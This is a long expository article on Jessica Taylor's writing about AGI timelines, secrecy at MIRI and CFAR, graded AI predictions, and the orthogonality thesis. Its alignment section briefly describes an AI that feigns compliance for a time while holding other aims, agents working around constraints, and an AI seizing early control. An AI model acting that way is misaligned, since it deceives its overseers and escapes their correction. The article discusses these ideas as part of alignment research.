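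Taylor replied with the example of Bernie Madoff. She wrote that she didn't know how far Madoff was conscious of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. Madoff was a poor example, because he invented trades for his clients' statements and told the court that he had known it was criminal. Another commenter suggested Charles Ponzi, who started with a plausible business idea and may have kept trying to believe that he could repay his investors. Ponzi fits her argument better, but even he was paying old investors with new investors' money, and anyone with his books could have confirmed it. Nobody in 2019 could check a forecast about AGI that way.

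Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and several people the essay criticized were professors, so he did not see why foolishness in industry should count against short timelines. Taylor replied that she wasn't arguing that because businesses were wrong, the opposite must be right. Another commenter thought nonprofits and universities had even stronger incentives than companies to call a technology dangerous, because people seek expert advice about dangerous things.

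His most damaging objection was that one could run the same analysis in reverse. Someone could list the reasons people have for supporting the Democratic Party, call the party a scam, and never mention that Republicans have similar reasons for supporting theirs. Evidence that would turn up whether or not a claim is true should not change anyone's mind. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, but said she could not have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines without lying. She added that a court doesn't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue for anything, since some cases turn out stronger than others.

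A different commenter wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks had all publicly said that AGI was far away. Many researchers feared that their field would lose credibility and funding when the excitement collapsed, especially those who had lived through earlier AI winters. These concerns about money and reputation also create pressure, but towards later dates. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better test than examples chosen by either side.

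He wrote that he was not against modeling social pressures altogether, but objected to doing it "at this level of resolution", with a few chosen examples and no attempt to weigh the biases on each side. Taylor invited critics who thought she had modeled the pressures wrongly to make concrete criticisms. But she did not estimate how much the pressures mattered, so a reader could not tell whether she thought they had shifted a sensible estimate by five years or fifty.

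The debate weakened Taylor's Marcus example. Alexander thought researchers might have reasons other than a conspiracy of silence for wanting colleagues to settle disagreements inside the field. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor whose tweet Taylor had quoted, agreed with much of the essay but said she had taken him slightly out of context. He said one of his standing disagreements with Marcus was that Marcus himself spoke too optimistically about AGI in the fairly near term. Another commenter thought Lipton had objected to Marcus's apparent claim to have said it all first. Taylor apologized and added a note to the essay linking to Lipton's reply. If Lipton was right, the exchange was a poor example of researchers punishing someone for long timelines.

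Vaniver, a MIRI employee and LessWrong administrator writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy. Vaniver thought it reasonable to dismiss the executives' forecast as inflated enthusiasm, but didn't accept that people should therefore discuss dangerous technology openly. Vaniver argued that scientists who suspected nuclear weapons were possible had good reason to keep quiet, and that someone who expects AGI soon because two techniques fit together would likewise bring it closer by saying so. Vaniver also doubted Taylor's interpretation of the silence. If people with long timelines feel free to publish and people with short ones feel obliged not to, the public debate will overrepresent long timelines even if everyone is honest.

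Taylor proposed letting a trusted arbiter look at the secret reasons. Vaniver asked whether any generally trusted arbiters existed, and Taylor replied that two people who disagree need only find a third whom they both trust. Another commenter suggested that organizations publish their probabilities for different dates, along with how much of their reasoning rests on arguments they won't share. Both ideas are practical, and either would have let outsiders learn something from an organization like the one in Taylor's opening.

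Her advice about secret evidence holds up. Outsiders should not change their views much on the word of an organization that benefits from being believed and won't let anyone check its claims. The incentives she described were also real, though she showed only that they existed. But they don't justify her conclusion that timelines are long. If people have a motive to exaggerate, that is a reason to set aside their testimony and rely on the technical evidence, which she did not present. Her use of the word "scam" made matters worse by suggesting that she had. One commenter, who had expected a crash in public opinion, wrote six years later that the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

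### Honesty and appeals to consequences

Taylor had already written about deception that nobody in particular is responsible for. "Act of Charity" (2018) is a fictional dialogue in which a passerby named Carl stops at a charity stall whose poster admits that it is all an act. The worker cheerfully explains that the charity misleads its donors. When Carl objects, the worker replies that such performance is normal, and that punishing one charity for it would create a scapegoat while everyone else carried on. The dialogue helps explain why Taylor could write "scam" and also deny that most people involved were consciously lying, since she was describing a system that rewards false claims and Alexander was asking about the people in it.

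"Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences" (2019) addresses the question on which she and Vaniver disagreed. An appeal to consequences is usually the fallacy of calling a claim false because its truth would be unwelcome. In the dialogue, Carter begins to criticize a charity that is supposed to save puppies from drowning, and Quinn interrupts to say that voicing such criticism is harmful, whether or not it is true. Carter answers that the harm depends on whether the charity does any good, which they would find out by discussing it. People who suppress true statements because of their effects lose the information they need to judge those effects.

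This is a strong argument about institutions that ask for trust or money. It is weaker for technical secrets, because a biologist can see that publishing instructions for making a pathogen would be dangerous without publishing them first. Both points apply to AI timelines. An organization asks the public to trust its forecast, much as the charity does with its claims, but the technical reasoning behind the forecast might help somebody build AGI.

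### The post about MIRI and CFAR

In October 2021 Taylor described how such questions had looked from the inside, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Together with MIRI and LessWrong, it was at the center of the rationalist community. Taylor wrote the piece after reading a former member's account of Leverage Research, another organization in the San Francisco Bay Area. Despite her criticisms, she wrote that she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google or academia.

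Her account begins at a conference in early 2017, where another attendee joked about a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher had been persuading people that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. She wrote that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to share this view and that MIRI became very secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

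MIRI publicly announced in 2018 that its research would be closed by default. A commenter in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a LessWrong thread about the announcement, thought this was a sensible way to protect researchers' focus. When Taylor's post appeared, another commenter pointed out that government contractors have stricter rules and may not even admit that some projects exist.

Taylor replied that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, but that this rule protected almost nothing. It hid only who had a secret project, which nobody could use to work out an advance in AI. Researchers could simply have said "I'm on a secret project." Because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, she inferred another motive, such as keeping people isolated and under control. Her criticism of the rule is convincing, but her inference about motive isn't. Managers often write clumsy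 rules out of caution, and it is easier to follow a ban on asking than to judge each answer. One commenter had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy for that reason. Taylor answered that the secrecy was compulsory.

General discussion of AI was treated as dangerous too, not only research results. Taylor wrote that people tried hard to convince her that AGI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. When she planned a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, she heard the objection that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. Someone in the community told her that if she expected AGI to come late, she must think she was a better judge of such things than Eliezer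 Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. She added in an edit that Yudkowsky himself would reject this reasoning.

Vaniver argued for keeping technical details secret because they might help someone build AI. An estimate based on public trends contains no such details, so it is hard to see what the objection to Taylor's blog post was meant to protect. However, her account relies only on her memory of what people told her.

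Taylor reported that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, and that a lot of discussion about possible corruption in such institutions was kept off the internet for the sake of public relations. She had felt anxious about writing anything even slightly critical. The limits on speech were also hard to complain about, because people who may not discuss them can't tell anyone what they are. She recalled the head of CFAR worrying that one critic was making a MIRI colleague think less of Yudkowsky, which would leave the community without agreed leaders. Alongside this recollection, Taylor published the head of CFAR's later explanation that she had been concerned about bias, because the critic only ever lowered people's opinions.

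A CFAR staff member disputed the general picture, writing that CFAR and MIRI had certainly not required staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, that CFAR's staff criticized the organization far more often than they praised it, and that CFAR had encouraged them to post their ideas on LessWrong for public comment. Taylor had not quite alleged that such agreements were required. She said nobody had pressured her to sign one, though she mentioned that MIRI had pressed members to sign a nondisclosure agreement years earlier, during a legal dispute. The staff member's other two points are real counterevidence about CFAR, but most of Taylor's complaints about secrecy concerned MIRI. Another person, who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI, reported a very different experience, did not think this made Taylor's false, and warned against treating the two organizations as one.

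Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her memories and that he valued her work on quantilizers. He also felt misunderstood. Taylor had described a MIRI plan to save the world in which a limited AI would design the nanotechnology needed to make a digital copy of a human mind, and a small group would then take control. Soares said this was his best concrete idea at the time, he had no great confidence in it, and by "we" he had meant humanity. He wanted every AGI project to think this concretely. Taylor linked to his correction from the post, but replied that she hadn't meant to imply that the plan was fixed or that the small group had to be MIRI.

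She published a follow-up in December 2021 called *Occupational Infohazards*, after a term for information that can do harm by being known. Soares responded in the comments that many of her claims again seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He said he had noticed a barrier in communicating with her since the end of her time at MIRI. His replies weaken her reports of what particular people meant. They cast much less doubt on the rule against asking about colleagues' projects, because its existence does not depend on how anyone interpreted a conversation.

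Some readers argued about what sort of organization MIRI was. One said that it couldn't decide between advocacy and research, which conflict because an advocate needs the problem to look hard and a researcher needs to find a way to make it easy. Another insisted that MIRI was purely a research organization, because it had said basically nothing for four years. Taylor thought that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017 and that its private research was probably not as good as its earlier public work, though she admitted that disillusionment might be making her overestimate the change. Outsiders had no way to assess the private research.

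## Prediction records and arguments about intelligence and values (2023–2026)

The 2019 dispute about timelines was largely about motives, because nobody could yet check the forecasts. At the end of 2023 Taylor began publishing yearly lists of AI predictions that could be checked later. Whenever she saw a dated prediction about AI, she set an email reminder for the date. The first list, *2023 in AI predictions*, arranges a selection of these predictions by due date. They range from a warning that the alignment problem would "hit us like a train" within 3 to 12 months to the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that AI would need centuries to surpass people at almost everything.

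A commenter objected that the list favored people who expected AGI soon and mostly left out the many who put the chance of AGI within three years below 30%. The objection was right, because a list of one side's forecasts can reveal only that side's mistakes. Taylor replied that long timelines stood out less because they seemed to her the default view, and that people around her made many specific, falsifiable claims about short ones. The commenter answered that a forecast of less than 1% for AGI by 2027 is also falsifiable, since AGI by then would show that the forecaster was badly wrong. Taylor added several forecasts of long timelines, including one that put transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%.

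In *2025 in AI predictions*, posted in January 2026, Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Taylor marked Amodei's prediction false "in the relevant sense" because she didn't think the number of lines was a relevant measure, though Amodei might well disagree. Gary Marcus, the critic of deep learning whom she had discussed in 2019, had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of an agreed set of tasks by the end of 2025, and she marked him correct.

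Taylor warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. The dates bias the results further, because a forecast that something will happen by 2025 can fail once 2025 ends, while a forecast that it won't happen before 2043 can fail only if it happens sooner. Aidan McLau had put 60% on one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, and Taylor marked this false. A true-or-false grade doesn't record how far off a date was, so a forecaster who is one year early gets the same mark as one who is decades early.

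### Taylor's own forecasts

Taylor also made her own forecasts, including one about a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She wouldn't have been surprised if AI solved this exact puzzle by July 2025, but she thought AI would probably still be unable to solve some similar puzzle that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated language models, especially the progress from reasoning models.

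Commenters on the first list had already gotten GPT-4 to solve some of these puzzles. One proposed a harder puzzle, a four-by-four grid of letters. One row and one column must each contain a single letter four times, another column must contain one letter three times, and every other row and column must have four different letters. (The rows AAAA, ABCD, ABDC and ABEF work.) The commenter gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would solve it by the end of 2024. Taylor combined it with seven unpublished puzzles of similar difficulty and predicted that the best model would probably not solve four of the eight by then. If she was wrong, she said, she might conclude that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she had thought. Her review of 2025 did not grade this forecast, and readers could not easily grade it themselves because she had held back seven of the puzzles.

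When asked for something harder, she named the 1998 video game *Ocarina of Time*. She thought AI would probably not finish it by 2033 if it could practice on Zelda games for at most 100 hours and could not read guides, exploit serious bugs, or get game-specific help from people who knew the game well. She chose it because it requires planning and puzzle-solving in an unfamiliar world. She was unimpressed by earlier systems that had mastered the game *Montezuma's Revenge* by trying random actions in each new room until something worked.

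The other commenter expected AI to succeed before 2033 and guessed that a serious effort would have a 25% chance of succeeding within two years. But the commenter pointed out that someone would have to train a new language model on data with everything about Zelda removed, and that there was little money in doing so. Taylor's forecast could therefore come true because nobody tries, which would be little evidence about whether AI can plan.

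### The 2019 essay in hindsight

In her 2019 essay, Taylor made a claim about incentives and doubted that deep learning could reason. Her views had shifted a little by the end of 2023. She wrote in the comments on *2023 in AI predictions* that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had surprised her and that language models were advancing faster than she had expected. Her long-term timelines had barely changed, because she thought AGI would need many technologies besides language models.

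Taylor's doubts about reasoning have not held up. She later admitted underestimating the progress of reasoning models, which are deep learning systems trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Their success makes it hard to maintain that deep learning systems can't reason.

It is less clear whether they amount to AGI, partly because people define the term so differently. One forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* defined AGI as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as the forecaster could, and another as doing every human job. Taylor wrote there that "AGI" was becoming a less useful term, so it was especially important to make predictions testable. The doubt in the 2019 essay that AGI would arrive within 20 years can't be settled until 2039 unless AGI arrives first, but the main technical reason for it no longer holds.

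None of this shows that Taylor was wrong about incentives. A company that profits from announcing short timelines has the same motive to do so whether or not they prove right. The commenter who returned to the essay six years later made a similar distinction, admitting to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects but still suspecting that "AGI" had been the wrong word for what the enthusiasts got right. The commenter added that some enthusiasts had made bad arguments in their hurry to reduce human thought to what machines could already do.

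### Why alignment might be difficult

Taylor had long timelines but did not think alignment was easy. In "A case for AI alignment being difficult" (December 2023), she explained in her own terms an argument she had learned mainly from Yudkowsky. It starts with what human values are, since it makes no sense to align an AI with something that doesn't exist. She assumed that the brain contains something like one or more approximate expected utility maximizers, which would give human values definite content.

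An aligned AI would then have to optimize someone else's utility function. People's values are framed in human concepts, and the AI may model the world in quite different ones, so its designers would need a way to translate between the two. Good behavior in the short term would not show that they had succeeded, because an AI with other aims also benefits from complying for a while. A capable general agent also tends to find ways around constraints that obstruct its goals. Taylor thought the argument was useful even if alignment turned out to be manageable, because it identifies the difficulties that a good design must avoid.

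"Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview" (September 2024) criticizes Yudkowsky's project of developing a philosophy precise enough to use in writing programs and quick enough to give adequate answers within years or decades. It was meant to build on formal theories of rationality, such as Bayesian probability and expected utility, and eventually replace much of academic philosophy. Taylor did not find his failure to build a safe AGI very informative, since success had always been unlikely. She found the failure of the philosophical project more interesting, because it had promised a general method for reaching conclusions about nearly everything.

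### Orthogonal, diagonal and oblique

Two weeks later, in "The Obliqueness Thesis", Taylor questioned an assumption that her 2023 argument had shared with Yudkowsky's, that one can separate what an agent wants from how well it thinks. The usual statement of this is the orthogonality thesis. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips. Taylor preferred to work with Yudkowsky's version, because it comes in a weak and a strong form, and she contrasted both with two other positions:

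- Weak orthogonality: agents of any intelligence can exist with any kind of goal.
- Strong orthogonality: a goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of computing the goal itself.
- Diagonality: final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.
- Obliqueness: strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false, and agents don't divide neatly into values that intelligence leaves alone and beliefs that intelligence drives to one answer.

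Taylor formulated the diagonality thesis after reading the philosopher Nick Land, who argues that advanced intelligence ends up pursuing more intelligence. She argued only briefly against the thesis, because few of her readers believed it. Her argument was that even an ideally rational agent needs a utility function and initial probabilities for claims it can never test, and rationality alone doesn't determine either.

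Her first argument against strong orthogonality is that agents with limited computing power tend to change their values as they become more intelligent. An ideal agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent. No real agent can do all the necessary calculations in a complicated world, so weak agents rely on shortcuts, and their preferences are often inconsistent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each of three swaps that leave it with the item it started with. More intelligent agents have reason to remove such inconsistencies, which means changing some of their preferences.

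This counts against the idea that intelligence has no effect on values. But it constrains whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other, not what they are about. An agent can want paperclips or staples with perfect consistency, as Taylor's own case against diagonality implies.

### Trading beliefs for values

The second argument is that observing an agent's behavior isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Consider two equally likely worlds. Action A has a value of 4 in the first world and 0 in the second, while action B has a value of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The expected value of A is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and that of B is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, so the agent chooses A.

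Suppose a second agent gives the first world double weight, so that its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, but cares half as much about what happens there. For this agent, A is worth 2 in the first world and 0 in the second, while B is worth 0.5 and 2. The expected value of A is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, and that of B is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so the ratio is still 4 to 3 in favor of A. The same adjustment works for any set of worlds and any actions, so the two agents always make the same choices even though their beliefs and values differ. Taylor infers that since beliefs plainly depend on intelligence, values probably do too.

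She considered this weaker than the first argument. Both agents agree that A is better in the first world and B is better in the second, and they differ only in how much weight they give each world, so trades of this kind can't turn an agent that wants paperclips into one that wants staples. Taylor also mentioned a more general version, in which every agent maximizes the same quantity U and they differ only in their beliefs about which outcomes have high U. That version can describe any pair of agents, but if no evidence could change a belief about U, it is hard to see how such a belief differs from a value.

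Taylor's third argument uses logical induction, a market-based method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, to suggest that beliefs can't be divided into a part that changes with thought and a fixed part that counts as values. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. A logical inductor can end up with many different probabilities for these, so its beliefs do not all converge, which counts against diagonality. However, one usually can't tell in advance which statements these are, and the inductor keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs, so its beliefs about them are not fixed either.

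Taylor suggests adding symbols for utility to the inductor's language. The inductor's judgments about how good outcomes are would then become more consistent over time, which she counts as a change in the agent's values. This is convincing if the axioms leave utility partly undetermined. But if the designers define utility by an explicit program, the inductor's estimates would still change, but they would approach the program's output, and the goal would stay the same. The argument is therefore strongest for agents like people, whose values nobody has written down.

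### New concepts and new symmetries

An explicit program has to refer to something, and Taylor's argument from ontology concerns what happens when an agent changes its ontology, or theory of what exists. Evolution gave people desires for things like food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics, and neither is a concept in physics. An agent that adopts a better ontology needs a way to carry its old values over.

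Ideally, a new theory would agree with the old one and only add detail, but Taylor argues that physics has not progressed that way. She compares the problem to having a floor plan of a house with some rooms missing and others connected wrongly. Matching the plan to the real layout means distorting it somewhere. One could look for the translation with the least distortion, but someone has to decide how to measure distortion, and she thinks that choice is more a preference than a matter of rationality. This is the best of her arguments, because it applies even to a goal that designers have specified carefully. She concedes that a satisfactory method of translation would change her mind.

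Ontology also affects the length of an agent's description. Taylor takes strong orthogonality to imply that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. A goal that reuses concepts the mind already has takes less extra code, so some combinations are more natural than others. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be correlated. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's wording, because the code saved on some goals does not make other goals require more.

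Taylor next argues that people who think more about ethics notice symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. Someone may feel that personal identity depends on being made of the same atoms, then give this up after concluding that identical arrangements of atoms are interchangeable. Others come to accept that torturing one person is better than putting dust specks in the eyes of an enormous number of people. Taylor claims only that these views are more common among people who have thought about the issues, and does not argue for the views themselves. She gives no data for this claim, and people who enjoy such arguments may have been more inclined to accept the conclusions from the start.

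She adds that human brains show no sign of keeping values in a separate component. People form values partly through language and reflection, and a philosopher such as Peter Singer can change both what others say they value and how they act. If people have no separate value component, it is unclear what an AI is supposed to be aligned with, which was the starting assumption of her 2023 argument.

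### Taylor's answers to Yudkowsky

In his main argument for orthogonality, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips should have none either. Taylor mostly accepts this, but she points out that it replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about aliens, which is the exchange between beliefs and values she had described. As people became more intelligent, they would revise their beliefs about what the aliens reward and what counts as a paperclip.

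Yudkowsky also argues that the space of possible minds is very large. Taylor agrees, but says this shows only that strange agents are possible, not how common they would be. Yudkowsky adds that an agent has reason to protect its goals from change. Taylor accepts a version of this, since a logical inductor that kept changing its probabilities for unprovable statements would lose money to traders.

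Taylor leaves open how far values depart from either extreme. She guessed that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but immediately added that she didn't know what question this answered. One critic replied that a theory of obliqueness is meaningless unless it specifies the angles, and that researchers who can't estimate the relationship should treat goals and intelligence as independent. The complaint about the angle is fair, but assuming independence is also a guess about the angle, and the money-pump and ontology arguments give reasons to doubt it.

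### Possible agents and likely agents

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the orthogonality thesis is about what could exist or what is likely to exist. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for the thesis shows only that logic and physics allow nearly every combination of intelligence and motivation. Obliqueness is compatible with that, so Yudkowsky's defenders can accept most of what Taylor says about how minds tend to develop and still hold that a paperclip maximizer is possible, which is enough to show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good behavior.

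Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on ethics and decision theory, asked what difference the thesis made in practice. If superintelligent AIs don't all end up with the same values, it still matters which values they have. Yudkowsky had also expected values to change with reflection, and had proposed aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

Taylor replied that the difference was large. She thought it impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have, and recommended focusing on modest increases in intelligence and on limiting how far values drift along the way. She also opposed AI regulation "on the margin", though she admitted she had no full argument for this. Dai answered that her failure to find a good way to translate values between ontologies was very weak evidence that none exists. He is right, and "impossible" goes beyond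 the essay, where she said only that she was not convinced a satisfactory solution exists.

The writer lumpenspace, who had introduced Taylor to Land's work, made the opposite criticism in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). lumpenspace accepts that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, but argues that values move in a particular direction. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't, so it should win a long competition. lumpenspace doesn't claim that the winner would be kind to people.

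Critics replied that strong orthogonality concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and was never meant to imply that every goal is equally likely to win a competition. Another commenter cited ants as an example of success without much intelligence. The essay also suggests that a mind capable of taking over the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that people still care about their values even though they know evolution produced those values by accident. The hardest case for lumpenspace is an AI that gains control early and then faces no rivals. In the essay, lumpenspace argues that staying in control would require more and more intelligence. However, an AI could use that intelligence to protect its supply of paperclips.

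Taylor had continued to write about these subjects in 2025, in essays on moral naturalism and on measuring intelligence, and she joined the discussion under lumpenspace's post. She described a mind with several parts, one of which scores possible futures by a simple rule. If the other parts became more intelligent and that one did not, they might develop drives of their own and work around it, somewhat as people use contraception despite what evolution selected for. She acknowledged the main objection, that a paperclip maximizer could spend most of the universe's history improving its intelligence and start making paperclips only near the end. Such an agent would have to keep its final goal separate from everything it did to achieve that goal. Taylor thought some kinds of minds could do this but doubted that human brains could.
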